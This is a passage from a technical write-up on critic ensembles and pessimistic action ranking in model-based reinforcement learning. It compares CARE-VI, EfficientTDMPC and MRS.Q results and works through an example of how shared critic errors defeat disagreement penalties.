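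A separate test supports that idea. The experimenters took 512 recorded states from each of four tasks and planned from each state twice, once with a single model and critic and once with the average of all eight estimates. They then carried out the chosen actions in the simulator for three steps and added the critics' estimate of the later return. Plans chosen with one model and critic had very high predicted scores but were often worse than the learned policy's action. Plans chosen with the average had lower predicted scores that were closer to the simulator results. Because each measured return still ended with the critics' estimate, the test mainly exposes errors in the predicted states and rewards, not in the critics.

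EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final average score with 57% fewer environment steps. Most of the changes behind this, including the averaging and a longer planning horizon, were not pessimistic. The thesis also reports that on 13 humanoid tasks with hands, MRS.Q's final returns were 1.50 times BMPC's and EfficientTDMPC's were 1.58 times. On seven hard dog and humanoid tasks from DMControl, where EfficientTDMPC used no penalty, MRS.Q's were 0.82 times BMPC's and EfficientTDMPC's were 1.15 times. This fits the idea that pessimism should vary by task, but the two agents differ in many other ways. The thesis also ran EfficientTDMPC with up to four training updates per step, which tends to raise its scores.

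### Counting false improvements

Average returns don't show how often a critic prefers a worse action. In *CARE-VI*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted these mistakes directly in a small artificial problem. Their method, which is for agents without a planner, samples several possible next actions and uses a promising one to raise the critic's training target. This helps only if that action really is better.

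The experimenters defined a false improvement as a case where the estimated gain over a starting action is positive but the true gain is negative. Each trial had 64 candidate actions, each a single number between −1 and 1. Two critics ranked the candidates and a third checked the winner's value. All three had independent errors that grew with the action's distance from zero. They ran 5,000 trials on each of three value functions: one nearly flat, one with two peaks and one with a single sharp peak.

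Choosing the candidate with the highest score from one critic produced the most false improvements on all three functions. Ranking by the mean of two critics minus their disagreement produced fewer. The full rule, which also used the third critic's estimate and made a smaller correction when the evidence was weak, produced the fewest. On the two functions with peaks, however, the simpler pessimistic ranking had a larger average true gain despite making more mistakes, so a rule that rarely accepts a worse action may also pass up large improvements.

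The problem's design favours pessimism. The errors are independent, and the best action on each function lies where the errors are fairly small. As in the two-group example, the noisy candidates are mostly the worse ones, so penalising disagreement should help.

Zou and colleagues also added CARE-VI to three standard algorithms on four simulated robot tasks. It had the highest average return in all 12 combinations, with three training runs for each. Some leads were tiny, such as 8,512 against 8,487 for the next best method. Replacing the cautious ranking with the critics' plain average and a fixed-size shortlist lowered returns by 4.4% on average. This is evidence that cautious ranking can improve training targets, but the candidates came from the learned policy with added noise, and a planner searches much more widely.

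### Shared errors and rejected good plans

Disagreement can reveal only errors that differ between critics. Another experiment in *CARE-VI* can be adapted to show the problem. The true value of an action $a$ is $1 - a^2$, so the best action is 0, worth 1. Two critics overrate actions near 0.55, which are worth about 0.70, by 0.45 and 0.225. Ignoring noise, these are the scores at 0.55:

| Errors of the two critics | Mean score | Disagreement | Mean minus disagreement |
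|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.225 | 1.04 | 0.225 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 |

When the two critics make different errors, the disagreement penalty lowers the bad action's score below the best action's. If both critics overrate the bad action by 0.45, they agree and the penalty has no effect. Taking the minimum of their estimates would also leave the bad action's score at 1.15.

Shared errors are likely. MRS.Q's ten critics learn from the same transitions, take input from the same encoder and train towards the same target, so all ten learn any overestimate that remains after the minimum is taken in the target. MolmoAct2's success rate fell sharply even though its ten-critic ensemble already subtracted half a standard deviation from each score. A larger penalty might have helped if the critics' scores for the harmful actions differed widely, but not if they were all similarly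 too high.

The opposite failure is to reject a good plan because it is unfamiliar, as happens to C in the example when the penalty doubles. An agent that collects its own data may never stop rejecting such a plan, because the critics' estimates need data from the plan to agree, and the agent won't collect that data while the penalty keeps the plan from being chosen. Reducing the penalty, or occasionally trying a high-scoring but uncertain plan, would give the critics a chance to learn its value. Such trials aren't possible with a fixed dataset.
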